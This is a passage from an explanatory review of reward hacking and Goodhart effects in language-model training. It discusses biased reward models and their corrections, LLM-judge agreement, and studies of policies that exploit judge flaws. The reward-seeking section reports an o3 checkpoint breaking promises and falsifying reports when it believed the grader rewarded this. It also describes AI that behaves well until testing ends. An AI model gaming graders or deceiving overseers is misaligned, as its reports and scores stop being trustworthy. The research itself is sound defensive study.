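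The content half of the test is weaker than its name suggests, because Akter and colleagues require the content variants, like the format variants, to pass a check that they keep the original's meaning. A fall in score on the content variants therefore mostly shows that the grader is sensitive to wording, so a low $G$ is poor evidence that the answer's substance earned its score. A developer who wants to explain a divergence should also run the test on the evaluation judge, because a format that both graders overrate would add little to the gap.

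When the detector flagged gaming, Akter and colleagues cut the scores of the offending answers by 20%, varied the judge or filtered the training data. The policy's win rate with human raters rose from 52.1% to 60.4%.

### Penalizing the feature

Once developers know that a reward overrates length, subtracting something for length seems an obvious fix, and it also looks like a good test of the diagnosis. Lamparth and colleagues found that it can create a different problem. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO and a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. Each row of the table averages four runs:

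| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Accuracy on open trivia questions | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and got more trivia questions wrong. Training without a penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which removing the credit for one feature shifts the optimization pressure to another.

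Their explanation is that the reward model also favors confident answers. Expressing doubt takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found biases toward overconfidence, length and flattery in five high-quality reward models.

The experiment supports the general warning better than this particular explanation. The difference between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. They also used only one policy and one reward model, and the accuracy under the heaviest penalty is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

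A developer who used the length penalty as a diagnostic test could easily misread the result. If the gap remained after the answers became shorter, the developer might conclude that length had not caused it, when in fact the policy had switched to another feature that the reward overrates.

### A correction that passed its own check

Developers can also correct the reward itself. One published method fits a smooth curve that predicts reward from length across a large set of answers, then subtracts the prediction from each answer's reward. By design, this leaves almost no correlation between reward and length across the whole set, but it can create a bias among the answers to a single prompt.

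Suppose an easy question gets answers of 50 and 100 words, each with a reward of 1, and a hard question gets answers of 500 and 550 words, each with a reward of 3. Length makes no difference within either question, but a straight-line fit over all four answers gives about 0.0044 points per word. Subtracting that line removes the overall correlation between length and reward, but the longer answer to each question now scores 0.22 points less than the shorter one. Best-of-n and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt, so they would now favor short answers for no good reason.

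Lamparth and colleagues applied the method to five reward models, each of which chose among 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model. On general instructions, the average strength of the overall correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04, so the method appeared to work. But among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the reward models switched from favoring long answers to favoring short ones.

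With the correction, two reward models chose worse answers in comparisons that adjusted for length, two chose better ones and one showed no clear difference. All these effects were smaller than two percentage points. On mathematics problems, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The overall correlation didn't predict where the correction would fail.

Fein and colleagues have a different correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. In the same experiment, it weakened the correlation within prompts for all five models and improved the choices of four of them on general instructions. The two teams share several members, so an independent comparison would be useful.

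### What a correction does to other features

The side effects of a correction depend on which features go together in the starting policy's answers. If the features are jointly normal and the reward is a weighted sum of them, the formula for the ideal trained policy gives a simple result. Removing a length term with weight 1 from the reward changes the average of any other feature $F$ by

$$\Delta F = -\frac{\text{Cov}(F, L)}{\beta}$$

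If longer answers tend to be more hesitant, confidence and length have a negative covariance, so removing the credit for length raises confidence. It also makes answers less informative if longer answers tend to contain more information.

The covariance in this formula is measured over the starting policy's own answers. A benchmark usually scores a fixed set of answers from other sources, where the covariance may be different. Lamparth and colleagues prove that benchmark scores are therefore not enough to judge a correction. They construct four starting policies and apply the same corrected reward to each. Every benchmark score is the same in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of its answers. Yet quality improves in two cases and falls in the other two. In one of the cases where it improves, another feature unrelated to quality also shifts.

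None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-n or a short training run with at least two different starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers as well as quality. Even then, the result covers only the measured features.

If quality falls and none of the measured features has shifted, the developers can try removing only part of the credit for length. If a smaller correction improves quality, the original one was too strong. If no correction of any size helps, length probably did indicate quality, and some credit for it was justified.

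## When is the policy aiming at its grader?

Noisy grading, unfamiliar answers and misleading features can all make the training reward diverge from the judge's score, even if the policy has no information about its grader. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy scores well because it is trying to. Correcting a flaw in the grader may be enough if the policy found it by chance, but a policy that is aiming at the grader will probably look for another one.

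The scores alone can't distinguish these cases, because both policies may give the same answers. A policy that aims at its grader may show no divergence as long as the grader rewards good work.

### Three definitions

Garrabrant's definition requires an agent whose goal conflicts with the developers', for example because both goals depend on the same limited resources. His most serious example is an AI that does what people want while it is too weak to do otherwise, then later pursues its own goal.

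Manheim and Garrabrant separate the cobra effect, where the regulator's incentive adds the metric to the agent's goals, from adversarial misalignment, where the agent already has a different goal. For adversarial misalignment, they write the regulator's and the agent's metrics as

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

where $G_R$ and $G_A$ are the two goals and $X$ is the part of the regulator's metric that has nothing to do with the regulator's goal. Suppose $X$ averages zero and is independent of the agent's goal. Over all cases, the agent's metric is then uncorrelated with its goal, because the two rise together when $X$ is positive and move in opposite directions when it is negative. But the regulator keeps the cases with a high $M_R$, where $X$ is usually positive, and among those the agent's metric does track its goal. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes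 for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this choice of metric parasitic, since it is useless to the agent until the regulator selects.

In the cobra effect, the agent may change something the regulator had ignored, as the cobra breeders did, or it may select harder on the metric and make a regressional or extremal problem worse.

Gao and colleagues ask only for a policy that "actively manipulates the proxy". They don't mention a rival goal, and they don't explain what makes manipulation active. These definitions give different verdicts on the same policy:

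| Policy | Garrabrant | Manheim and Garrabrant | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a kind of answer that happened to earn reward | Not adversarial | Cobra effect, but only if reward counts as the policy's goal | Not adversarial |
| Tries to score well for its own sake | Adversarial if this conflicts with the developers' goal | Cobra effect | Adversarial |
| Tries to score well so that training leaves its other goals alone | Adversarial | Adversarial misalignment | Adversarial |

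*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the taxonomy as separating harmless drift in a proxy from "optimization that seeks the gap". This distinction is close to what a developer wants to know, but it leaves open how to recognize such optimization.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest how a policy like those Gao and colleagues describe could come to meet Garrabrant's definition of an agent. Optimization can itself produce an adversary, but only once it is powerful enough. An adversary also has a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating. Finding nothing adversarial in small models or early checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that larger models or later checkpoints aren't adversarial.

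### Is the category too broad?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional and extremal kinds describe statistical relationships, while the adversarial kind describes an agent. Because the definitions use such different terms, it is hard to show that the kinds don't overlap or that they cover every case.

The critic also finds the adversarial kind very broad, and two of the critic's own examples illustrate this. In one, a programmer training an agent to navigate a room set no penalty for leaving it. Penalties inside the room were common and rewards hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once. In the other, executives at Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, inflated earnings figures because they received bonuses for reporting higher earnings. The executives knew how the company would judge them, whereas the agent could learn to leave without knowing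 that anyone was scoring it.

The critic later withdrew part of the objection, accepting that Goodhart's law may not fit a single formalism and that the adversarial kind is worth keeping. The critic still wanted to subdivide it, for instance by separating rewards that peak in the wrong place from rewards that peak in the right place but are misleading on the way there.

Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had said this kind was less clear than the others, and that he had set out to subdivide it in his later paper. That paper lists five ways agents can cause failures for one another. They range from accidental steering, where several agents together push a system past a limit that none would have reached alone, to an opponent taking direct control of another agent's reward. According to Manheim, all five are single-agent failures set off by misaligned goals or poor coordination. An agent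 can "stumble into or intentionally exploit" the same weakness.

This answers the worry about overlap well, since a developer never has to choose between the adversarial label and one of the others. The five-part list helps less with breadth, because it classifies what agents do to one another, and a training run usually has one policy and a grader with no goal of its own.

### How a policy can exploit a grader by accident

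Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, including answers that the policy first gave by chance. An answer that fools a grader therefore doesn't prove that the policy is aiming at the grader, even if the answer fools several graders, as the refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment did.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how well chance and reinforcement predict which flaw a policy will exploit. They used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. An LLM judge compared each answer with a reference answer and supplied the only reward. Judges of this type sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, and the study covered 14 known patterns of such answers.

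A pattern can spread only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Lyu and colleagues therefore measured how often the starting policy produced each pattern, $\hat{p}$, and the judge's false-positive rate for it, meaning how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They call the product *exposure*. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded answers at the start is

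$$\text{exposure per step} = 256 \times \hat{p} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

For example, a pattern that makes up 4% of answers and passes 30% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that makes up 1% of answers and passes 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The policy collects more rewards from the common pattern, even though the judge is far more vulnerable to the rarer one.

Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers contained any of the patterns, too few for exploitation to begin within a short run. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that a pattern's frequency would not depend on how readily a judge accepted it.

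They then ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. A separate program checked the answers but had no effect on the reward. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of answers that used it, were wrong and still passed the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points and stayed there for two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs:

| Measurement made before training | Runs in which the highest-ranked pattern was the first one exploited |
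|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 6 of 12 |
| Frequency in the starting policy's answers | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern ranked highest on neither false-positive rate nor frequency, yet had the highest exposure.

Exposure had a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate when all exploited patterns were compared with all unexploited ones. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, the exploited pattern had the higher exposure in 97.4% of possible pairings and the higher false-positive rate in 93.7%. The 12 runs with exploitation also started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests.

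Exposure also predicted how soon exploitation began. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation started, as one would expect if a pattern has to be rewarded a certain number of times to take hold. In the main runs, patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by then.

Lyu and colleagues recorded further predictions before running ten more experiments. In six, they added only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that predictions based on exposure differed from those based on either false-positive rate or frequency. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first and approximately when. In the other four, they blocked one pattern and predicted which would replace it, and they were right three times. Predictions based on false-positive rates alone would have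 been wrong all four times.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Exposure doesn't account for the judge's overall acceptance rate, which explains the one wrong prediction. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of all the starting policy's answers. Because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, the pattern brought almost no advantage.

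The same comparison helps explain why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of experiments that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the starting policy. Policies exploited the judge on the hard problems in seven pairs, and never on the easy ones. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, the advantage of an accepted answer is

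$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On hard prompts, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers early in training, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. On easy prompts they accepted about 64%, which gives about 0.7. A wrongly accepted answer therefore changes the policy much more on a hard prompt, where few honest answers receive any reward. The hard and easy prompts also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

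Exposure predicts only the first flaw that a policy exploits. In some runs, a pattern with a higher false-positive rate later replaced the first. Once one pattern fills most of a group, the average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. The GRPO formula can therefore produce this switch without any search for a better trick, even though the policy seems from outside to be searching for one.

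A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. When the same three starting policies were trained on hard problems with each of two judges, they exploited the more accurate judge (97.9%) in all three runs and the less accurate one (93.3%) in only one. The more accurate judge happened to be much more likely to accept the patterns that these policies produced.

None of these predictions refers to what the policy is trying to do. Some of the patterns are addressed directly to the grader. The policy produced them because the researchers had put them in its fine-tuning data, but to someone reading the answers they would look like strong evidence that it was aiming at the grader.

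Lyu and colleagues did not test whether the policy was aiming at its judge, and a policy that was might also begin with the flaw it met most often. Their result shows that a policy can exploit a flaw without aiming at the judge, but it does not rule out that this one was aiming. The result also comes from one small policy, a narrow type of problem and patterns that the researchers had made artificially common. A more capable model might work out a flaw that it had never produced by chance, and its starting frequencies would then be a poor guide to which flaws it would exploit.

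### What would count as evidence of aim?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. Here, a model believes something if it can repeat the information and also acts on it.

A policy can earn high reward without meeting this definition. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race, which it could do without any concept of a grader. A model can also seek reward without reward hacking, because it will behave well when its grader rewards good behaviour.

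One way to check whether a model is aiming at its grader is to read its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues examined checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions directed at the grader in 39–42%. Reading the reasoning can therefore miss cases, and the reasoning often has no clear connection to what the model finally does.

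Another way to check is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. A late o3 checkpoint answered 4. Such tests aren't decisive, because models can recognize the prompt as a test. In another example, a model passed by siding with users, but it did so because it reasoned that graders would reward it.

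### Changing the belief and keeping the task

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training instead. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what a grader and another party wanted. The documents left out how AI models behave, because the model might simply have copied that behaviour.

In early experiments, changing the model's belief about one party at a time did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to follow the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes may assume that users like it too, so a change in its behaviour could come from a wish to help users.

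The solution was to set the two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a coding style $f$ and users prefer the opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the shares of answers in which the two copies use style $f$, the *grader gap* is $p_1 - p_2$. It separates several kinds of policy, as these idealized cases show:

| Policy | Uses $f$ when the grader wants it and users don't | Uses $f$ when users want it and the grader doesn't | Grader gap |
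|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Follows users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Has a fixed habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |

This is the sharpest of these tests because both copies get the same task and prompt, and the only intended difference is who prefers what. A policy that had only learned a rewarding habit would keep it in both cases. The test does change two beliefs at once, about the grader and about the other party, but it has to do so to rule out the explanation that the model is trying to please users.

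*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, applies the test to four checkpoints of the o3 run. It uses three coding choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and sets the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew during training in all three comparisons. Gaps between pairs that excluded the grader changed much less, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authority. The grader gap clearly increased on some tests, but results were mixed on others.

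The most striking results concern honesty. In one test, the model can finish a coding task only by using a tool that it has promised its supervisor not to use. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
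| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was usually honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and usually dishonest when it believed the opposite. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before any of the documents. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much. This effect could lower all the rates, but it doesn't explain why the difference between the two beliefs was so much larger late in training.

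### Checking the test on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose aims they had set, training one version of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right party for each version on short programming tasks, but on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That is plausible, but it also means that the test was least reliable for the kind of policy developers most want to recognize.

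Models trained by someone else provide a more independent check. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two models on coding tasks in ways that led them to cheat on the tests. For one coding choice, the grader gap of its gpt-oss-120b model averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap for its Kimi K2.5 model was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood had separately judged that its gpt-oss-120b model had learned to seek reward more strongly than its Kimi model.

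The invented documents did not mention the cheating these models had learned, so the models' greater sensitivity to the grader's taste in coding style suggests that training had taught them something broader than a particular trick. A policy may start with an accidental exploit and later come to aim at its grader, because following the grader is useful in many more tasks than most tricks are. Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues followed a policy through that change.

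### What remains uncertain

A positive grader gap doesn't show why a policy follows its grader. The policy might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid having its goals changed. Højmark and colleagues do not try to separate these motives, so their test can't distinguish Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra effect from adversarial misalignment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, describes current models' misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", which is a reason not to assume a policy has a single, settled aim.

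A gap of zero is also ambiguous, because the policy may ignore its grader or may have failed to learn or recall the documents' content. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. They found that models sometimes answered direct questions about the new beliefs correctly but did not use those beliefs in more complicated tasks.

Fine-tuning may change more than the model's beliefs. The documents may also make one party more convincing than another. Højmark and colleagues argue that this could distort the size of a single gap but not its growth between checkpoints. That argument holds only if later checkpoints do not respond to the documents differently for other reasons. They checked several such explanations, including better learning from the documents and longer reasoning, and found none that accounted for the growth.

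All the evidence about growth comes from one o3 run, mostly on short programming tasks, so it is uncertain how far the trend applies to other models. The method may also stop working. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the method works only because models have not yet learned to distrust the documents used to change their beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also worry that future models may notice the change and hide their preferences.

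Even a large grader gap would not show that aiming at the grader caused a particular divergence. A policy might use its grader's preferred style of quotation mark while its training reward rises for an unrelated reason, such as padding. To test for a causal link, a developer would need to change the policy's beliefs about the feature that separates the training reward from the judge. For example, a policy that had been adding headings to score well with its grader should add fewer after being told that the grader penalizes them and users want them. If it kept adding them, and other checks showed that it believed what it had been told, a habit reinforced by training would be the better explanation.

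## Why can two judges agree overall and still prefer different answers?

Developers often compare two judges on a fixed set of answers before training starts. High agreement doesn't guarantee that both will reward the same behaviour, because most agreement figures are averages over prompts, answers or criteria. Two judges can do well on such an average and still choose different answers to the same prompt.

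### Agreement about prompts

Suppose two judges each grade two answers to an easy question and two to a hard one:

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, first answer | 9 | 8 |
| Easy question, second answer | 8 | 9 |
| Hard question, first answer | 3 | 2 |
| Hard question, second answer | 2 | 3 |

The two judges' scores for the four answers have a correlation of 0.95, yet the judges prefer different answers to both questions. They agree only that the easy question got better answers.

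Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separates the two kinds of agreement by splitting the score of answer $i$ to prompt $x$ into the prompt's mean and a remainder:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

Because best-of-n and GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt, $\mu_x$ cancels and only the remainders matter. The overall correlation mixes both parts. If prompt means account for shares $B_1$ and $B_2$ of the variance in the two sets of scores, then

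$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_1 B_2} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B_1)(1-B_2)}$$

In the example, the two judges' prompt means have a correlation of 1, the remainders have a correlation of −1, and differences between prompts account for 36/37 of the variance. The formula gives an overall correlation of 36/37 − 1/37 = 35/37, or about 0.95.

Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four answers, three from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts' average scores accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in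 the reference scores. By the formula, agreement about which prompts had higher-scoring answers therefore contributed about 0.41 of the 0.47, and agreement about which answers to the same prompt were better contributed only 0.06.

To measure what this means for best-of-n, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible improvement the judge's choices captured:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choices} - \text{quality of random choices}}{\text{quality of the best choices} - \text{quality of random choices}}$$

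GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice.

Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, it preferred the same answer as the reference 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin toss lowers that agreement to 55.2%.

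Asking for a direct comparison restored some of the lost information. Across 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 gave ties on 59.8% when it scored the answers separately but only 3.9% when it compared them side by side. Recovery for choosing between two answers rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the task easier.

The benefit disappeared in a stricter test, where the judge chose among four answers by comparing all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores, while GPT-5's was 68.6% and 79.8%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's results are so far above its 21.0% in the main experiment that recovery figures from different samples aren't comparable. Still, given the drop within each test, a developer should test pairwise judging on the actual selection task before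 adopting it.

Landesberg then compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation was lower within prompts than overall for every judge. But the overall correlation ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, so it was a fair guide to which judge was better, though not to how well any of them would choose answers.

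The overall correlation also depends on which answers are included. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful answers to the main experiment, it rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar answers apart. In best-of-n and GRPO, all the answers to a prompt come from the same policy and may be very similar. Landesberg tested this case in a pilot with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the exact figure is uncertain.

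A prompt's mean score matters when someone selects answers across prompts, for example to build a training set. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to select the top 30% of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's mean from the scores left the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but it made the selected answers less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A grader's agreement within prompts is therefore the right measure for best-of-n or GRPO, but not for filtering a dataset.

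### Agreement about systems

Judges can also agree about which models are better while disagreeing about individual answers. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), Pires, Bonás and colleagues had 23 models answer 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judicial posts. Four LLM judges graded every answer from 0 to 10 using the official rubrics, and each judge's average scores gave a ranking of the models. Kendall's $W$ measures how similar several rankings are. If $m$ judges rank $n$ models and $T_i$ is the sum of the ranks that model $i$ receives, then

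$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (T_i - \bar{T})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

A $W$ of 1 means all the rankings are identical, and 0 means every model's ranks add up to the same total. The four judges had a $W$ of 0.984.

Agreement on the models' ranking is weaker evidence of agreement on single answers than it looks. Suppose two judges' scores for an answer typically differ by 2 points, in either direction at random. Averaging over 74 questions shrinks the typical difference to $2/\sqrt{74}$, or about 0.23 points. The models' average scores ranged from 1.82 to 6.97, so differences of that size would rarely change the ranking. Pires and colleagues reported no agreement figure for single answers. The judges may also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

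Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both levels on the same answers. Five judges compared pairs of answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena "battles" between nine models, and Han and Kim checked the judges' verdicts against the users' votes. The table gives Cohen's $\kappa$, which measures agreement on single verdicts (0 at chance level, 1 for perfect agreement), and Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

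| Judge | Agreement on single verdicts ($\kappa$) | Agreement on the ranking of models ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Haiku often disagreed with the users, yet its ranking reversed only 2 of the 36 pairs of models, while Luna's reversed 15. Averaging removes disagreements that affect all models equally but keeps those that favour particular models, and Luna favoured Anthropic's models much more than the users did. Han and Kim had predicted a median $\tau$ above 0.8, but it was 0.67, so stable rankings are not guaranteed.

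The low values of $\kappa$ don't all reflect poor judging. Only one user voted on each battle, and that user may have preferred an answer that most people would consider worse. A sample of 25 verdicts from Haiku reliably identified the users' preferred model in 22 of 23 clear comparisons, while in eight of them it took 50 or more of the users' own votes.

Judges also agree more easily when the models they rank are very different. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a review of LLM judges of search results, calls it an open question whether these judges can reliably detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems. Successive checkpoints of one policy usually differ far less than the 23 models in Magis-Bench, so a high $W$ there is weak evidence that two judges would agree on which checkpoint is best, and even weaker evidence that they would reward the same individual answers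 during training.

### Agreement by chance

Two judges who give nearly every answer the same verdict will agree often even if neither can identify the exceptions. Suppose each judge marks 100 answers as safe or unsafe:

| | Mostly safe answers | Evenly mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges say safe | 90 | 45 |
| Only judge A says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Only judge B says unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Both judges say unsafe | 0 | 45 |
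| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's $\kappa$ | −0.05 | 0.80 |

The expected agreement comes from how often each judge uses each verdict. In the first column, both judges say "safe" 95% of the time, so two judges who answered at random at that rate would agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of answers. Cohen's $\kappa$ compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the expected agreement $p_e$:

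$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The two judges in the first column never call the same answer unsafe. If one provided the training reward and the other checked the policy, you couldn't tell this from their 90% agreement.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found large differences between the two measures in practice. Six judges answered yes-or-no questions about responses from GPT-4o-mini. Some responses gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance, and others replied to requests involving violence, crime or similar harms. Krippendorff's $\alpha$ corrects for chance in much the same way as $\kappa$ but works with more than two judges. These are the results in English:

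| Question | Type of request | Agreement | Krippendorff's $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | Advice and decisions | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Is the response safe? | Violence and similar harms | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Did the model refuse? | Advice and decisions | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Did the model refuse? | Violence and similar harms | 95.5% | 0.90 |

The judges agreed about refusals more often when the request was for advice, but only because the model rarely refused those requests. They agreed much better on which responses were refusals when the data contained many of them.

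The negative $\alpha$ for the safety of advice could come from judges consistently applying different standards rather than answering at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges mostly marked it safe. If one of six judges called everything unsafe and the other five called everything safe, 10 of the 15 pairs of judges would always agree. Agreement would be 67% and $\alpha$ would be −0.2.

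Chance correction can also make good judges look poor. Suppose two judges are each right 95% of the time and make their errors independently. They agree on 90.5% of answers, however many of the answers are unsafe. But $\kappa$ is 0.81 if half the answers are unsafe and 0.25 if only 2% are. The same problem affects rubrics. If training raises the share of answers that meet a criterion from half to nearly all, $\kappa$ may fall although neither judge has changed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both agreement and $\kappa$, and the four counts behind them are even more useful.

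The counts also show whether one judge is stricter. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges marked claims as passed or failed, and their agreement ($\kappa$) ranged from 0.58 to 0.77. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.1% of the claims. Disagreements among the three judges came largely from differences in strictness.

Judges with similar accuracy can also make different mistakes. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on plans for calling software tools. On difficult requests without a reference solution, agreement between each judge's scores and those of an automatic checker was between 77% and 82%. But even when the judges could see the reference solution, the average $\kappa$ between pairs of judges was only about 0.42.

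### Agreement about qualities

Two judges may choose different answers because they see different qualities in them, or because they see the same qualities but weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They had 21 LLM judges choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. In separate questions, each judge compared the same answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy. Cao and colleagues asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted the result only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

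Among the 19 models in the main comparison, two judges who chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons, and two who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9%. The comparison excludes two small models because they usually picked whichever answer came second.

For example, the judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insightfulness found the first more insightful.

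Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute counted towards each judge's choices. Let $d_k$ be 1 if the judge finds more of attribute $k$ in answer A, −1 if it finds more in answer B, and 0 if its verdict is unclear. They fitted weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$ to

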